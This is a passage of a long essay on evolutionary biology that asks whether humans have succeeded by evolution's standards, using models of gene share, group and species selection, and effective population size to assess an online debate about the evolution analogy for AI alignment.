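Adding livestock to the weight of people nearly triples the total, to 1,100 million tonnes. Cattle and pigs exist in such numbers because people wanted them, and they eat grass and crops from land that people control. The combined figure is therefore more informative than the weight of people alone for measuring human power over the living world. Greenspoon and colleagues use the comparison as a sign of human impact on other species.

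Adding livestock to the human total is a mistake when measuring human fitness, because cattle are neither offspring nor kin. If a herd allows a family to raise another child, the count of people already includes that child, so adding the cattle would count the same benefit twice.

The weight of livestock also depends heavily on what people choose to eat. If everyone gave up beef and dairy, the combined weight of humans and their livestock could fall by hundreds of millions of tonnes without any drop in the number of people. The human population might even be larger, because some of the land that now grows cattle feed could grow food for people instead.

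## Number of copies versus share of the gene pool

TekhneMakre and other commenters on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objected that selection is measured by an allele's share of the gene pool, not its number of copies. If that is right, Cannell's first premise is about the wrong quantity. A small model shows how the two can diverge.

### The equations for size and share

The simplest case is a haploid organism, which carries one copy of each gene, so an allele has as many copies as it has carriers. Let N be the number of individuals and p the share of them that carry allele A. Each carrier leaves w_A surviving offspring on average, each non-carrier leaves w_a, and the parents then die. The next generation has pN·w_A carriers and (1 − p)N·w_a non-carriers. Adding them gives the new population size:

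N′ = w̄N, where w̄ = p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_a is the average fitness.

Dividing the number of carriers by that total gives A's new share:

p′ = p·w_A / w̄

N has cancelled out of the second equation. The ratio w_A/w̄ is A's relative fitness, and nothing else affects its share.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 individuals carry A, and carriers leave 3 offspring each while the others leave 1.75. The next generation has 600 carriers and 1,400 non-carriers. The population has doubled, and A's share has risen from 20 to 30 per cent. If everyone had left twice as many offspring, the population would have quadrupled to 4,000, but A's share would still have been 30 per cent.

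Relative fitness also always averages one, because each fitness is divided by the population average. In the example, it is 1.5 for carriers and 0.875 for the rest, and 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. A species has the same average relative fitness during a population boom as in the generation before it dies out. One person can raise their own genes' share of the gene pool, but only if the share of other people's genes falls. A whole species can therefore neither succeed nor fail on this measure, so Cannell cannot use it to say that humans are doing well.

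*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) uses a textbook example in which two genotypes start with 10 individuals each, one with a fitness of 3 and the other with a fitness of 4. After seven generations, the less fit genotype has 21,870 members, more than 2,000 times as many as it began with. But the other has 163,840, so the less fit genotype has fallen from half of the population to 12 per cent, and selection is removing it even though its numbers are growing.

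### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

In that example, both genotypes at least gain copies. TekhneMakre proposed a harder case with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of A in the species makes every member reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy helps every member reproduce slightly more.

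Suppose non-carriers of gene A have a fitness of 1.02 − 0.1p and carriers have 1.05 times that fitness, so A's share of the gene pool always grows. If A starts at 1 per cent, the equations give the following history.

| Generation | Share of A | Fitness of carriers | Average fitness | Population (start = 100) | Copies of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.070 | 1.020 | 100 | 1 |
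| 85 | 39% | 1.030 | 1.000 | about 330 | about 130 |
| 109 | 67% | 1.000 | 0.985 | about 280 | about 190 |
| 188 | 99% | 0.967 | 0.967 | about 30 | about 30 |

The population grows at first because A is too rare to do much harm. It peaks when about 39 per cent of its members carry A. The number of copies of A keeps increasing until A's share is about two-thirds, then falls while the share continues to rise. Once everyone carries A, average fitness is 0.92 × 1.05 = 0.966, and the population halves about every 20 generations. If it began with 10,000 members, it would be down to one about 230 generations after the end of the table. A real species might fare better, since the survivors would have more food each, but A would have the same advantage over its rival.

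For gene B, suppose non-carriers have a fitness of 0.98 + 0.1p, where p is now B's share, and carriers have 0.95 times that fitness. A species in which everyone carried B would grow by 2.6 per cent per generation, and one without B would shrink by 2 per cent. B still disappears, because non-carriers are always about 5 per cent fitter than carriers. Starting from half of the population, B falls to 1 per cent in about 90 generations.

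This gave the thread a clear test, because if evolution favoured the total number of copies, B should spread and A should not. One participant said he would change his mind if anyone could show, by simulation or argument, that B becomes common. B cannot become common in a single population that mixes freely. Cannell replied that a gene as harmful as A would eventually die out along with its species, which creates pressure for defences against such genes. Such pressure requires selection between groups or species, which TekhneMakre thinks contributed very little to the design of humans.

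### Real cases

Roughly equal numbers of boys and girls are born, which is evidence that selection favours a gene's share of the gene pool rather than its total number of copies. In *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines two groups in which every mother has four children. Mothers in the first group have two sons and two daughters, and mothers in the second have one son and three daughters. Because one man can father children with several women, the second group has 50 per cent more grandchildren and 125 per cent more great-grandchildren. If selection favoured the total number of copies, girls should greatly outnumber boys.

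A species with fewer males could grow faster, but selection does not favour having mostly daughters, because every child has one father and one mother. If each mother has three daughters and one son, a son has on average three times as many children as a daughter. If daughters have four children each, a mother of four sons would have 48 grandchildren, against 24 for her neighbours. Alleles for bearing sons therefore spread until parents invest about equally in the two sexes. Roughly half of human babies are boys, as this reasoning predicts.

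Some alleles, called segregation distorters, gain share by getting into more than the usual half of their carriers' offspring. Yudkowsky describes one on the male sex chromosome of some mice that makes its carriers father only sons, all of whom inherit it. He cites no study for the mice. A carrier has twice as many sons as other males, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every generation. Suppose 1 male in 1,000 carries the distorter at the start, and there are 100,000 females, each with two surviving offspring. After ten generations, half the males would carry it and about 41,000 females would be left. After five more, there would be about eight females. The distorter would then make up close to 100 per cent of its gene pool, but the population would be nearly extinct.

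Biologists have produced such a collapse in the laboratory. A gene drive is a genetic element that biases inheritance in its own favour, and engineers can build one that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported releasing such a drive among caged malaria mosquitoes. Although females with two copies were sterile, the drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the caged populations died out because they stopped producing eggs. Conditions in the wild might slow a drive, for example if distant groups survive because it never reaches them. But the experiment shows that an allele can rise to a 100 per cent share of the gene pool and, by doing so, cause the population's extinction.

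Transposons, stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, raise a different problem for counting copies. Yudkowsky reports that one class, the P elements, spread to every population of a fruit fly species within 50 years in the twentieth century. Another, the Alu sequence, has up to a million copies in a human genome. Transposons cause mutations, most of them harmful. But if the number of copies measured evolutionary success, Alu would be several hundred thousand times as successful as a typical gene that helps to build the brain. Cannell avoids this result by counting only the genes that define humans, but that restriction is his own and not part of how selection works.

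Ordinary competition can also reduce a population's fitness. Sotala takes an example from the textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick, in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The trees get more light and water, so they spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit. Each tree then leaves fewer offspring than a bush did when there were only bushes.

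This is consistent with the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher in 1930, although people often take the theorem to mean that average fitness will rise. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explains that the theorem concerns only the change in average fitness due to changes in gene frequencies. When gene A's share is one-half, its spread in the next generation would raise average fitness by about 0.0006 if the fitness of carriers and non-carriers stayed the same. But the extra copies lower everyone's fitness by about twice that amount, so the average falls.

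### Replies in defence of counting copies

Some of Cannell's readers find it absurd to measure evolutionary success by share of the gene pool, because a gene could then succeed even as its species died out. One of them imagined a gene that cut a population from a million to ten but raised its own share to 100 per cent, and said that everyone would call this an evolutionary failure. Cannell's own definition of failure, the extinction of the species, also implies that a gene can gain share and still fail. Others in the thread asked by what standard it was a failure, since selection has no foresight and does nothing to avoid extinction as such. They are right about how selection works. The first reader is right that a species' death is a poor outcome by most standards people care about, but those standards play no part in selection.

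TekhneMakre concedes more to Cannell on species that have room to grow. While food and space are plentiful, an allele that helps its carriers raise more young usually adds to the population without taking anything from other members. Alleles that increase in number then also tend to increase their share of the gene pool. Once the species has filled its niche, the population cannot grow, and one allele can gain copies only if another loses them.

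Humans have repeatedly enlarged their niche, through farming and later fertiliser and medicine, so this concession may cover more of their history than it would for most species. The two measures still aren't equivalent, since Gene A gained share for 85 generations in a growing population while slowing that growth.

A technical point also supports Cannell. A commenter on *Does natural selection, in general, really go by inclusive relative reproductive fitness?* notes that the original derivations of natural selection use absolute fitness. Relative fitness is a convenient way to rewrite them when population size is constant. When size changes, and crowding alters which variants do best, biologists have to return to absolute numbers. Relative fitness is therefore not the more fundamental quantity, since an allele's share changes because carriers and non-carriers leave different absolute numbers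 of offspring.

Cannell's best reply is that many alleles now have far more copies than they had before farming. Most estimates of the world population shortly before farming, some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, are between 1 and 10 million. If it was 5 million, an allele with a frequency of 30 per cent had 2 × 5 million × 0.3 = 3 million copies, since each person carries two copies of the gene. At the same frequency among today's 8.2 billion people, it has about 4.9 billion copies, or 1,640 times as many. If its frequency had fallen by a third, to 20 per cent, it would still have over 1,000 times as many copies as before. Even if the early population was 10 million, an allele whose frequency stayed the same would now have 820 times as many copies.

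Almost every allele that was common then and is common now has therefore multiplied enormously. Few species can match that, and it can fairly be called success for human genes. But alleles that selection opposed multiplied along with those it favoured. Suppose an allele began at 50 per cent, and its carriers left 1 per cent fewer offspring than non-carriers in every generation since farming began. After 370 generations, or about 10,000 years, its share would have fallen to roughly 2.4 per cent, but it would still have nearly 80 times as many copies as at the start. Counting copies therefore doesn't show which alleles selection favoured, because the growth of the whole population is so much larger than the difference between them.

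### Whether fitness is a target

Cannell and TekhneMakre began by arguing over which quantity evolution optimises, but Sotala doubts that it optimises either. He imagines keeping 100 peppered moths and preferring light-coloured ones. The allele for lightness has a frequency of 60 per cent. He lets all the light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half the dark ones. Each copy of the light allele leaves 45 copies in the next generation, against an average of 40, so its share rises to 0.6 × 45/40 = 67.5 per cent. The same equation for share holds here, although moths carry two copies of each gene.

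The breeder wanted light moths. Fitness only measures how strongly he favoured the light allele, and if he had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness. Sotala argues that birds and soot select moths in nature as the breeder did. In England, light moths were better hidden until factories blackened some cities, which made dark moths harder to see. When the air became cleaner, light moths returned. Selection favoured different colours at different times, and "fitness" was a name for whatever it favoured at the time.

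He finds support in two textbooks on evolution, which warn against treating evolution as an agent and, as far as he could see, never describe it as optimising for fitness. The paper *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) partly supports him. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That explains why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. But Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, quotes textbooks on life histories and animal behaviour that assume, within limits, that "natural selection maximizes fitness". Researchers in those fields use the assumption to predict how animals will behave, not to track alleles.

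A reader of Sotala's post replied that the breeder differs from the birds because he chooses a colour first, and fitness follows from his choice. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour survives and reproduces better, and that colour becomes more common, so the favoured colour isn't arbitrary. Survival and reproduction explain why dark moths spread in sooty cities and light ones elsewhere, which a list of the favoured colours would not explain. Another reader added that one could describe selection as favouring a single conditional trait all along, such as long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat.

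These replies identify what the favoured traits have in common, but they don't provide the target Cannell needs, which is a score for the state of the world, one that selection tends to raise. The equation for share of the gene pool describes both the moths and gene A, but gene A drives the population towards zero.

Sotala argues that selection favoured particular desires, including the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and that most people still have them. He says people have always weighed children against other things. Before modern contraception, foragers, for whom children were a burden, limited their families by infanticide and neglect. A critic objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already borne the heavy demands of pregnancy. Sotala accepted that the two are not equivalent, and that a motive can persist after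 its effects on fitness have changed. But he rejects the stronger claim that modern human behaviour has nothing to do with what selection favoured. He thinks developers could keep an AI's training goal more constant than selection ever was, and takes this as weak evidence for the hopeful conclusion that the AI would go on pursuing that goal.

TekhneMakre similarly concluded during the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that evolution has no goals for anyone to be misaligned with. It doesn't plan or rank distant futures as better or worse. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. This change doesn't undermine the warning about AI, which requires only a difference between what a process selected for and what the resulting agent wants. Cannell's argument is harder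 to repair, because a large population cannot show that humans fulfilled evolution's goal if evolution has none.

Cannell answered that evolutionary algorithms clearly optimise, and that the direction in which natural evolution pushes a population serves as its goal. But the programmer writes down the score for an evolutionary algorithm. In nature we have to infer the direction from what spreads, and gene A spreads even though it reduces the number of copies.

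### Comparing copies with comparing motives

When people have more than enough surviving children to replace themselves, the population grows, and an allele can become more numerous even if its carriers leave no more descendants than other people. Its share of the gene pool rises when its carriers leave more descendants than others do, so only the share can show whether selection now favours an inherited difference in what people want.

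When a population grows as fast as ours has since 1850, an allele can become more numerous even as its share of the gene pool falls. Suppose a rare allele made people slightly less interested in having children, so that its carriers had 10 per cent fewer than average. Over the six and a half generations since 1850, its share would have fallen by about half. But because the population grew nearly sevenfold, there would now be more than three times as many copies. Anyone who counted only copies would conclude that the weaker interest in children had helped carriers pass on their genes. One would have to compare carriers with other people to see that the allele's share was falling.

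## Whether a species can be fit

A species cannot increase its share of its own gene pool, but it can grow faster or last longer than other species. Since the 1960s, biologists have argued about whether natural selection acts on whole groups and species as well as on their members. If it does, the human species might be fitter than its rivals, and the size of its population could be evidence of that.

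### Fast deer and fast herds

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. Wolves tend to catch the slowest deer, so faster deer leave more young, and after many generations every deer in the herd is fast. The herd's speed is just the combined result of selection on individual deer. A fleet herd would have features that evolved because they helped the herd. If some deer stood guard while others fed, and left fewer young overall as a result, competition between herds might be needed to explain their behavior.

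Wilson (2024) writes in *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* that few biologists had appreciated that adaptations that benefit a group need special conditions. Traits that help an individual outcompete its neighbours are often bad for the group. Williams's critics accept this. Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, call his book a landmark, although they disagree with him about group selection.

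The size of the human population could simply be the sum of what individuals do, just as a herd of deer is fast because each deer is fast. If billions of people raise children for their own reasons, the population grows without any selection among species.

### Changes between groups and within them

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price worked out an equation that separates the two kinds of change. Take several groups of equal size. Let p be the share of a group's members who carry some allele, W the average number of surviving offspring per member, and w̄ the average of W across all the groups. The change in the allele's overall share is:

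Δp̄ = [Cov(W, p) + E(W·Δp)] / w̄

The covariance, Cov(W, p), is positive when groups with a larger share of carriers grow faster. The other term averages the change in that share within each group, giving more weight to groups that grow more.

TekhneMakre's imaginary gene B, which helps everyone but leaves its carriers with fewer offspring than non-carriers, disappears from a population that mixes freely. Suppose instead the population is two separate groups of 100. In each group, a non-carrier leaves 1 + 2.5p offspring, where p is the fraction of the group that carries B, and a carrier leaves 0.5 fewer.

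| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per carrier | 2.5 | 1.0 | |
| Offspring per non-carrier | 3.0 | 1.5 | |
| Carriers in the next generation | 200 of 260 (77%) | 20 of 140 (14%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |

Carriers' share falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with more carriers grows much faster. Dividing the covariance, 0.18, by w̄, which is 2, shows that the difference between groups adds 9 percentage points to the carriers' overall share. Changes within the groups subtract 4.

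Hamilton's theory of help among relatives gives the same answer. Selection favours help when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit and c the cost. In this example, a carrier lives, on average, in a group with 68 per cent carriers, and a non-carrier in one with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, is r. With a benefit of 2.5, rb is 0.9, which is more than the cost of 0.5. In a review of Birch's *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*, Brusse and Sterelny explain that Birch accepts this mathematical equivalence but still distinguishes between the causes. Carriers may live together because they are kin, or because the population consists of distinct and lasting groups.

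Gene B's gain depends on carriers living together. If all 400 offspring mixed and then formed two groups with 55 per cent carriers in each, the covariance would be zero, and gene B's overall share would fall to 49 per cent in one generation. If the groups never mixed, its share would fall towards zero in both.

Doubling everyone's number of offspring would not change the allele's share, just as in a single population. If there is only one group, the covariance is zero no matter how fast that group grows.

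To get a covariance for humans, we have to compare them with other species. Suppose there were 5 million people and 1 million other great apes when farming began, and there are 8.2 billion people and half a million other great apes now. Any trait that all humans have and no other ape has would have gone from 83 to 99.99 per cent of the combined population. Large brains therefore covary strongly with growth, but so do chins, which no other ape has. We can use the equation to find which traits increased, but not which of them caused the increase.

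The same comparison is a problem for Cannell, because chimpanzees also seek food, sex and status, and mothers care for their infants. A trait that is equally common in every species does not covary with growth, so these broad motives cannot by themselves explain why humans multiplied and chimpanzees did not. The explanation must include something that differs between the species, such as language, technology or the particular form the motives take in humans.

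### The births and deaths of species

In the example, a group's fitness was the average number of offspring its members left. Philosophers of biology such as Samir Okasha distinguish this from a group's ability to avoid extinction and start new groups. By the second measure, groups 1 and 2 did equally well because neither died out or split, although group 1 ended up with almost twice as many members.

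Palaeontologists who study species selection judge species by whether they survive and split. A species reproduces when a new species branches off from it, and dies when it goes extinct. Suppose two families of snails begin with ten species each, and new species arise at a rate of 25 per cent per million years in both. If extinction removes 20 per cent of species per million years in one family and 15 per cent in the other, they will have about 27 and 67 species after 20 million years. The family whose species last longer becomes more diverse, however many snails each species contains.

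*Artificial Species Selection*, an essay on the blog Extinct, explains that for this to be selection, species must also pass the trait that makes the difference on to the new species that branch off from them. Some theorists add that the trait must belong to the species and not merely to its members. Geographic range is a common example, since a species can occupy three continents but an individual member cannot.

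In this theory, population size is a trait that can affect a species' fitness, not a measure of that fitness. A large population may protect a species from extinction, much as large antlers may help a stag win mates. But Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Alternative models of speciation in the context of phylogeny* describes an imaginary species that multiplies so fast that it exhausts the resources it needs and dies out.

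Simpson, in *The case for species selection*, reports that there is no evidence that species with fitter members do better as species. The relation was negative in one fossil group, the ostracods, tiny shrimp-like animals studied by Fernandes Martins and colleagues. Males of some ostracod species invest heavily in competing for mates, and species with the most intense competition were about ten times as likely to die out as those with the least. Selection among males had favoured traits that seem to have made their species die out sooner.

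Species selection favours lineages that produce many lasting species, and humans have done poorly by that standard. *Homo sapiens* has left no daughter species and is the only surviving hominin, the branch that separated from the chimpanzees' some 7 million years ago. Rodents and bats, which have thousands of living species, have done far better. *A Conversation with Joyce Havstad about Species Selection* quotes the palaeontologist David Jablonski, who wrote in 2008 that living things today appear to be in "a massive experiment" in species selection. Humans take part in that experiment mainly by driving other species extinct.

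### Selection for whatever exists

Katja Grace proposed a much broader standard in 2023. She accepted that people do not spread their genes especially well, because if they did, families in such a rich era would have fifty children. But she argued that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours anything that comes into existence, survives or gets copied, including genes, ideas, tools and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By that standard, humans may be doing astonishingly well, because they have a reasonable chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting a very long time, which few things could do. Grace found it surprising that urges suited to 200,000 BC had brought humans within reach of this. She also acknowledged a large risk that humanity will destroy itself first.

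The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that this was group selection under the name "existence". Like TekhneMakre, he pointed out that selection can favour individuals who drive their group to extinction. He added that no term in the Price equation rewards total existence.

Gwern is right about the equation as biologists normally use it, since doubling everyone's number of offspring leaves the result unchanged. His claim that Grace is invoking group selection is less accurate, because group selection requires many groups that differ and compete, while Grace's principle applies even to a single rock.

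Some philosophers have also extended the Price equation to things that persist without reproducing. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, uses such an extension to argue that Gaia, the system of life on Earth and its surroundings, could have adaptations if selection occurs among its parts, such as ecosystems. To see how persistence can change a population, suppose a beach has 50 granite and 50 sandstone boulders, and 40 granite and 10 sandstone ones remain after a million years. Granite has risen from half of the boulders to 80 per cent because it lasts longer.

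This makes Gwern's reply a little too sweeping, but it helps Grace less than it might seem. The total number of boulders has halved, but the equation still measures only the difference between granite and sandstone. Sorting by durability also cannot build anything, because a surviving boulder doesn't make slightly tougher copies of itself, so improvements can't accumulate. Eyes and brains required many rounds of copying with small changes. If existence in general made humans, it did so almost entirely through ordinary selection of genes.

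Other readers found the standard too easy to meet. One said that almost any process would satisfy it, since even a universe that had run down into a uniform, lifeless state would persist very well. Another said that survival and expansion serve nearly any goal, as TekhneMakre says of technology. By Grace's standard, an AI that outlasted humanity would also be a success, whatever its makers had wanted. Most of her evidence is a forecast, so Cannell, who counts only the historical record, could not use it.

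### Whether competition between species is old enough

Cannell makes a narrower claim than Grace. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he says one can measure fitness for an individual, a larger population, or a whole species. He considers it irrelevant that most of the selection that shaped the brain took place within species. He compares species to corporations, which he says aim largely at profit even though most of their innovation comes from competition inside the firm.

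One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argued that species compete with each other, as individuals do. Some species have always left more descendants than others, such as the ancestor of the mammals or of the eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei). The commenter granted that more selection happens within species, but thought that selection between them had been significant throughout evolution. Another commenter noted that most species consist of local populations that exchange few genes. This slows the spread of a gene that benefits its carriers at the population's expense, and gives other populations time to outcompete the affected one.

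The two-group example correctly shows how a costly but helpful gene can spread in a divided population, and species do differ in how often they split and die out. But Rice (1995) warns in *A Genetical Theory of Species Selection* that sound logic does not establish that the process has much influence under realistic conditions. In the 7 million years since the split from chimpanzees, there have been roughly 260,000 generations of 27 years, with many births and deaths in each, but researchers have named only about twenty hominin species. That gives far too few splits and extinctions to shape something as intricate as the human brain, so selection within species must have done nearly all of the shaping.

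The corporate analogy also fails where Cannell's argument depends on it, because a species has no equivalent of a manager. Managers can see the accounts and dismiss an employee who wins a promotion by sabotaging colleagues. Competition among male ostracods, for example, continued even though it seems to have put their species at risk.

TekhneMakre objected that Cannell was choosing evolution's goal after seeing the result. If someone can pick an extreme outcome of a long search and say the search was for that outcome, no result could count as a failure. This is a little unfair, since Cannell says extinction would count as one. But the objection does apply when he treats the large human population as the goal, because nearly all the selection that produced human minds was for something else.

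In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separates four questions that biologists often confuse: which things face selection as units, which get copied, which benefit in the long run, and which end up with adaptations. Human population growth is evidence that the species has benefited, but not that selection acted on it as a unit or that people's motives are adaptations for enlarging it. A herd of deer can likewise benefit from its members' speed even if speed evolved because it helped individual deer.

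### Rival measures of success

People can still call a species successful without claiming that selection aimed at its success. Desmond and Ramsey (2023) argue in *The Manifold Challenges to Understanding Human Success*, the introduction to the essay collection *Human Success*, that no single measure of success exists. Species can rank differently by population size, geographic range and ecological dominance. Few large animals rival humans on any of these. But tardigrades, eight-legged animals about a ten-thousandth of our size, are also abundant and widespread, and the rise of humans has barely affected them.

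Daniel McShea, a contributor to the volume, points out that there are no values in nature. A biologist can treat many tendencies in the history of life as standards, but humans will not do well on all of them. For example, the extinctions that humans cause would count against them on a standard of diversity. Cannell's claim that humans succeed on "any reasonable measure" therefore depends on who decides which measures are reasonable.

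Humans look least impressive when measured by persistence. In a review of *Human Success*, Buskell gives the example of horseshoe crabs, whose four living species belong to a line that dates from the Ordovician period, more than 440 million years ago. But those species are much younger than the line, and humans, like all other living mammals, also descend from animals that were alive in the Ordovician. Horseshoe crabs stand out because their general form has changed so little.

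In her chapter, Susan Antón makes a fairer comparison, between one species and another. She argues that people usually measure human success against other primates, though our ancestors left the typical primate way of life nearly two million years ago. She would compare us with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that also spread across a vast territory and whose members could grow up differently in different environments. Buskell writes that this comparison makes our own spread easier to understand and less remarkable. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, 15 per cent as long as *Homo erectus*, which lasted almost two million.

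Antón's comparison bears directly on Cannell's arithmetic, which uses a typical great ape species as the standard of mild success. Humans would still easily outnumber *Homo erectus*, which, as Desmond and Ramsey note, had longer gaps between births and lived at much lower densities. But *Homo erectus* lasted much longer than our species has so far, though nobody knows how long ours will last. The lead *Homo erectus* has also depends partly on how researchers classify fossils, because some assign the early African ones to a separate species, *Homo ergaster*.

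The measures conflict completely for Neanderthals. They died out as a distinct population about 40,000 years ago, after interbreeding with our ancestors, but some of their alleles are now more numerous than ever. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherited roughly 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Across more than six billion people, that adds up to as much DNA as over 100 million Neanderthals would carry, far more than ever lived at one time.

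They also complicate Cannell's argument from the missing ruins of other intelligent species. Matt Grove, another contributor to *Human Success*, describes a "cognitive trap" in which some hominins came to depend on flexible minds and on knowledge that each generation had to learn from the last. He places *Homo erectus*, Neanderthals, the related Denisovans and ourselves in it, and only we survive. There is no sign that the others stopped wanting offspring, but their extinction shows that a large brain and a culture do not guarantee that a species will last.

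### What a short record can show

Our survival so far reveals little about how long our species can be expected to last, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a species has the same small chance of extinction every year and lasts L years on average. Its chance of surviving for T years is then e^(−T/L). If L is 2 million years, a species has an 86 per cent chance of reaching our age of 300,000 years. If L is only 500,000, the chance is still 55 per cent. Our survival therefore favours the longer average by only about 1.6 to one, and the evidence is weaker still because only survivors can ask the question.

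For most of those 300,000 years, before farming, small numbers of people lived by hunting and gathering. The roughly 10,000 years since then are a better test of how human motives work in new surroundings. A species that lasts 100,000 years on average has a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10,000, and one that lasts 2 million years on average has a chance of more than 99 per cent, so human survival since farming began barely helps us tell which average is right. It is strong evidence against the idea that life since farming ends a species within 3,000 years on average, because the chance of surviving this long would then be under 4 per cent.

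A species that is numerous and widespread is better protected from extinction than one that has merely survived. A drought or an epidemic could wipe out 100,000 apes in one forest, but would be very unlikely to kill eight billion people on six continents. A large population gives much less protection against a cause that reaches people everywhere, such as a change in how many children they want.

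## Why eight billion people carry the diversity of a small population

Humans number in the billions but are genetically very alike. Two copies of the human genome differ at about one position in 1,200, as would be expected in a population that had long numbered about 16,000. Geneticists call this figure the effective population size, or Nₑ, and the number of individuals alive the census population size. Nₑ is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation by chance as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, numbers stay constant, mating is random, and everyone has the same chance of leaving offspring.

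### Estimating size from differences

An idealised population of N individuals has 2N copies of each gene. Any two of them have a 1/(2N) chance of descending from the same copy in the previous generation, so on average their common ancestor lived 2N generations ago. If μ is the chance of a mutation at one position in one generation, each line of descent has since gained 2Nμ mutations per position. The two lines together have gained twice that, so the chance that two copies differ at a given position, written π, is:

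π = 4Nₑμ

*A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) uses 0.0008 as a typical value for human genetic diversity, close to the average of 26 populations around the world, and a mutation rate of 1.25 in 100 million in its simulations. Dividing 0.0008 by four times that rate gives an effective population of 16,000. *Whole Genome Analysis of SNV and Indel Polymorphism in Common Marmosets* gives a human average of 0.00087, which raises the result to 17,400. Estimates vary between populations, and older work used a mutation rate twice as high, which halves the result. Most estimates are between 10,000 and 20,000, so there are roughly half a million living people for every member of the effective population.

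An effective size of 16,000 doesn't mean that only 16,000 people were ever alive at one time. Lecture slides from Evomics (2018) explain that effective and census sizes can differ because only a few individuals breed, selection favours some over others, or populations divide into groups that seldom mix. For humans, though, the biggest reason is that diversity reflects an average of population size over a very long time.

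### Why recent growth hardly counts

A population of N loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its diversity by chance in each generation. Its effective size over many generations is therefore the harmonic mean of N, which is the reciprocal of the average of 1/N. Generations with small N affect this mean the most.

Imagine a population that numbered 10,000 for 9,600 generations and then 100 million for 400 generations, or about 11,000 years. Its effective size over the whole period is:

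10,000 / (9,600/10,000 + 400/100,000,000) ≈ 10,400

The ordinary average is about 4 million. Replacing 100 million with 8 billion barely changes the harmonic mean, because the large generations already add almost nothing to the sum of reciprocals. A fall in numbers has a much greater effect. If the last 400 generations had numbered 1,000 each, the effective size would have dropped to about 7,400.

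Growth nearly stops the loss of old diversity, but new diversity still comes from mutation, which is slow. Mutation adds 2μ to π in each generation, or 0.00001 over 400 generations, which is about 1 per cent of the present human value. Even with no further losses, human diversity would take about 32,000 generations, or more than 860,000 years, to double.

### Apes with more diversity and cattle with less

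The same delay works in reverse for the great apes, whose numbers have fallen. *Great ape genetic diversity and population history* (Prado-Martinez, Sudmant and Kidd, 2013) covers the genomes of 79 apes from all six species then recognised. The apes had more than twice as many variable positions as a sample of over a thousand people. Part of that difference comes from pooling several species, so comparing the two genome copies within single individuals is fairer. By that measure, non-African humans were among the least diverse groups, along with bonobos, western chimpanzees and eastern lowland gorillas.

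The table combines their figures for gorillas and orangutans with figures for chimpanzees and bonobos from *Bonobos Fall within the Genomic Variation of Chimpanzees*. The effective sizes are all calculated using the human mutation rate given above.

| Population | Differences per 1,000 positions | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Central chimpanzee | 2.4 | 48,000 |
| Eastern chimpanzee | 2.1 | 42,000 |
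| Nigerian-Cameroonian chimpanzee | 2.0 | 40,000 |
| Western lowland gorilla and orangutans | 1.6–2.4 | 32,000–48,000 |
| Bonobo | 0.9 | 18,000 |
| Human | 0.8 | 16,000 |
| Western chimpanzee | 0.8 | 16,000 |
| Eastern lowland gorilla | 0.8 | 16,000 |

The bonobo paper's own effective population sizes are lower, from 8,900 for western chimpanzees to 35,400 for central ones, because they imply a faster mutation rate, but the ranking is the same.

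Chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand at most, yet three of their four subspecies have at least twice as much genetic diversity as humans. They inherited that diversity from larger populations. According to *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics*, gorillas were probably at least ten times as numerous through most of their history as they are now. A species can lose most of its members long before it loses most of its diversity. Even a population reduced to 1,000 keeps 99.5 per cent of its diversity after ten generations. Diversity has not yet caught up with either the growth of the human population or the decline of the apes.

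Holstein cattle are both very numerous and very inbred, which makes them a more extreme case than humans in one respect. Farmers keep them in more than 150 countries. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* puts the effective population size of French Holsteins in 2017 at 96, or 0.003 per cent of their number, which implies about three million animals. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle* collects estimates for six other countries, which range from 49 to 127.

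The effective size is small mainly because breeders use a few outstanding bulls to father a great many calves. When the sexes differ in number, the effective size is 4 × males × females / (males + females). With millions of cows, this is very close to four times the number of bulls, so 24 unrelated bulls, all used equally, would give an effective size of 96. Breeders use more bulls than that, but many are related and some father far more calves than others.

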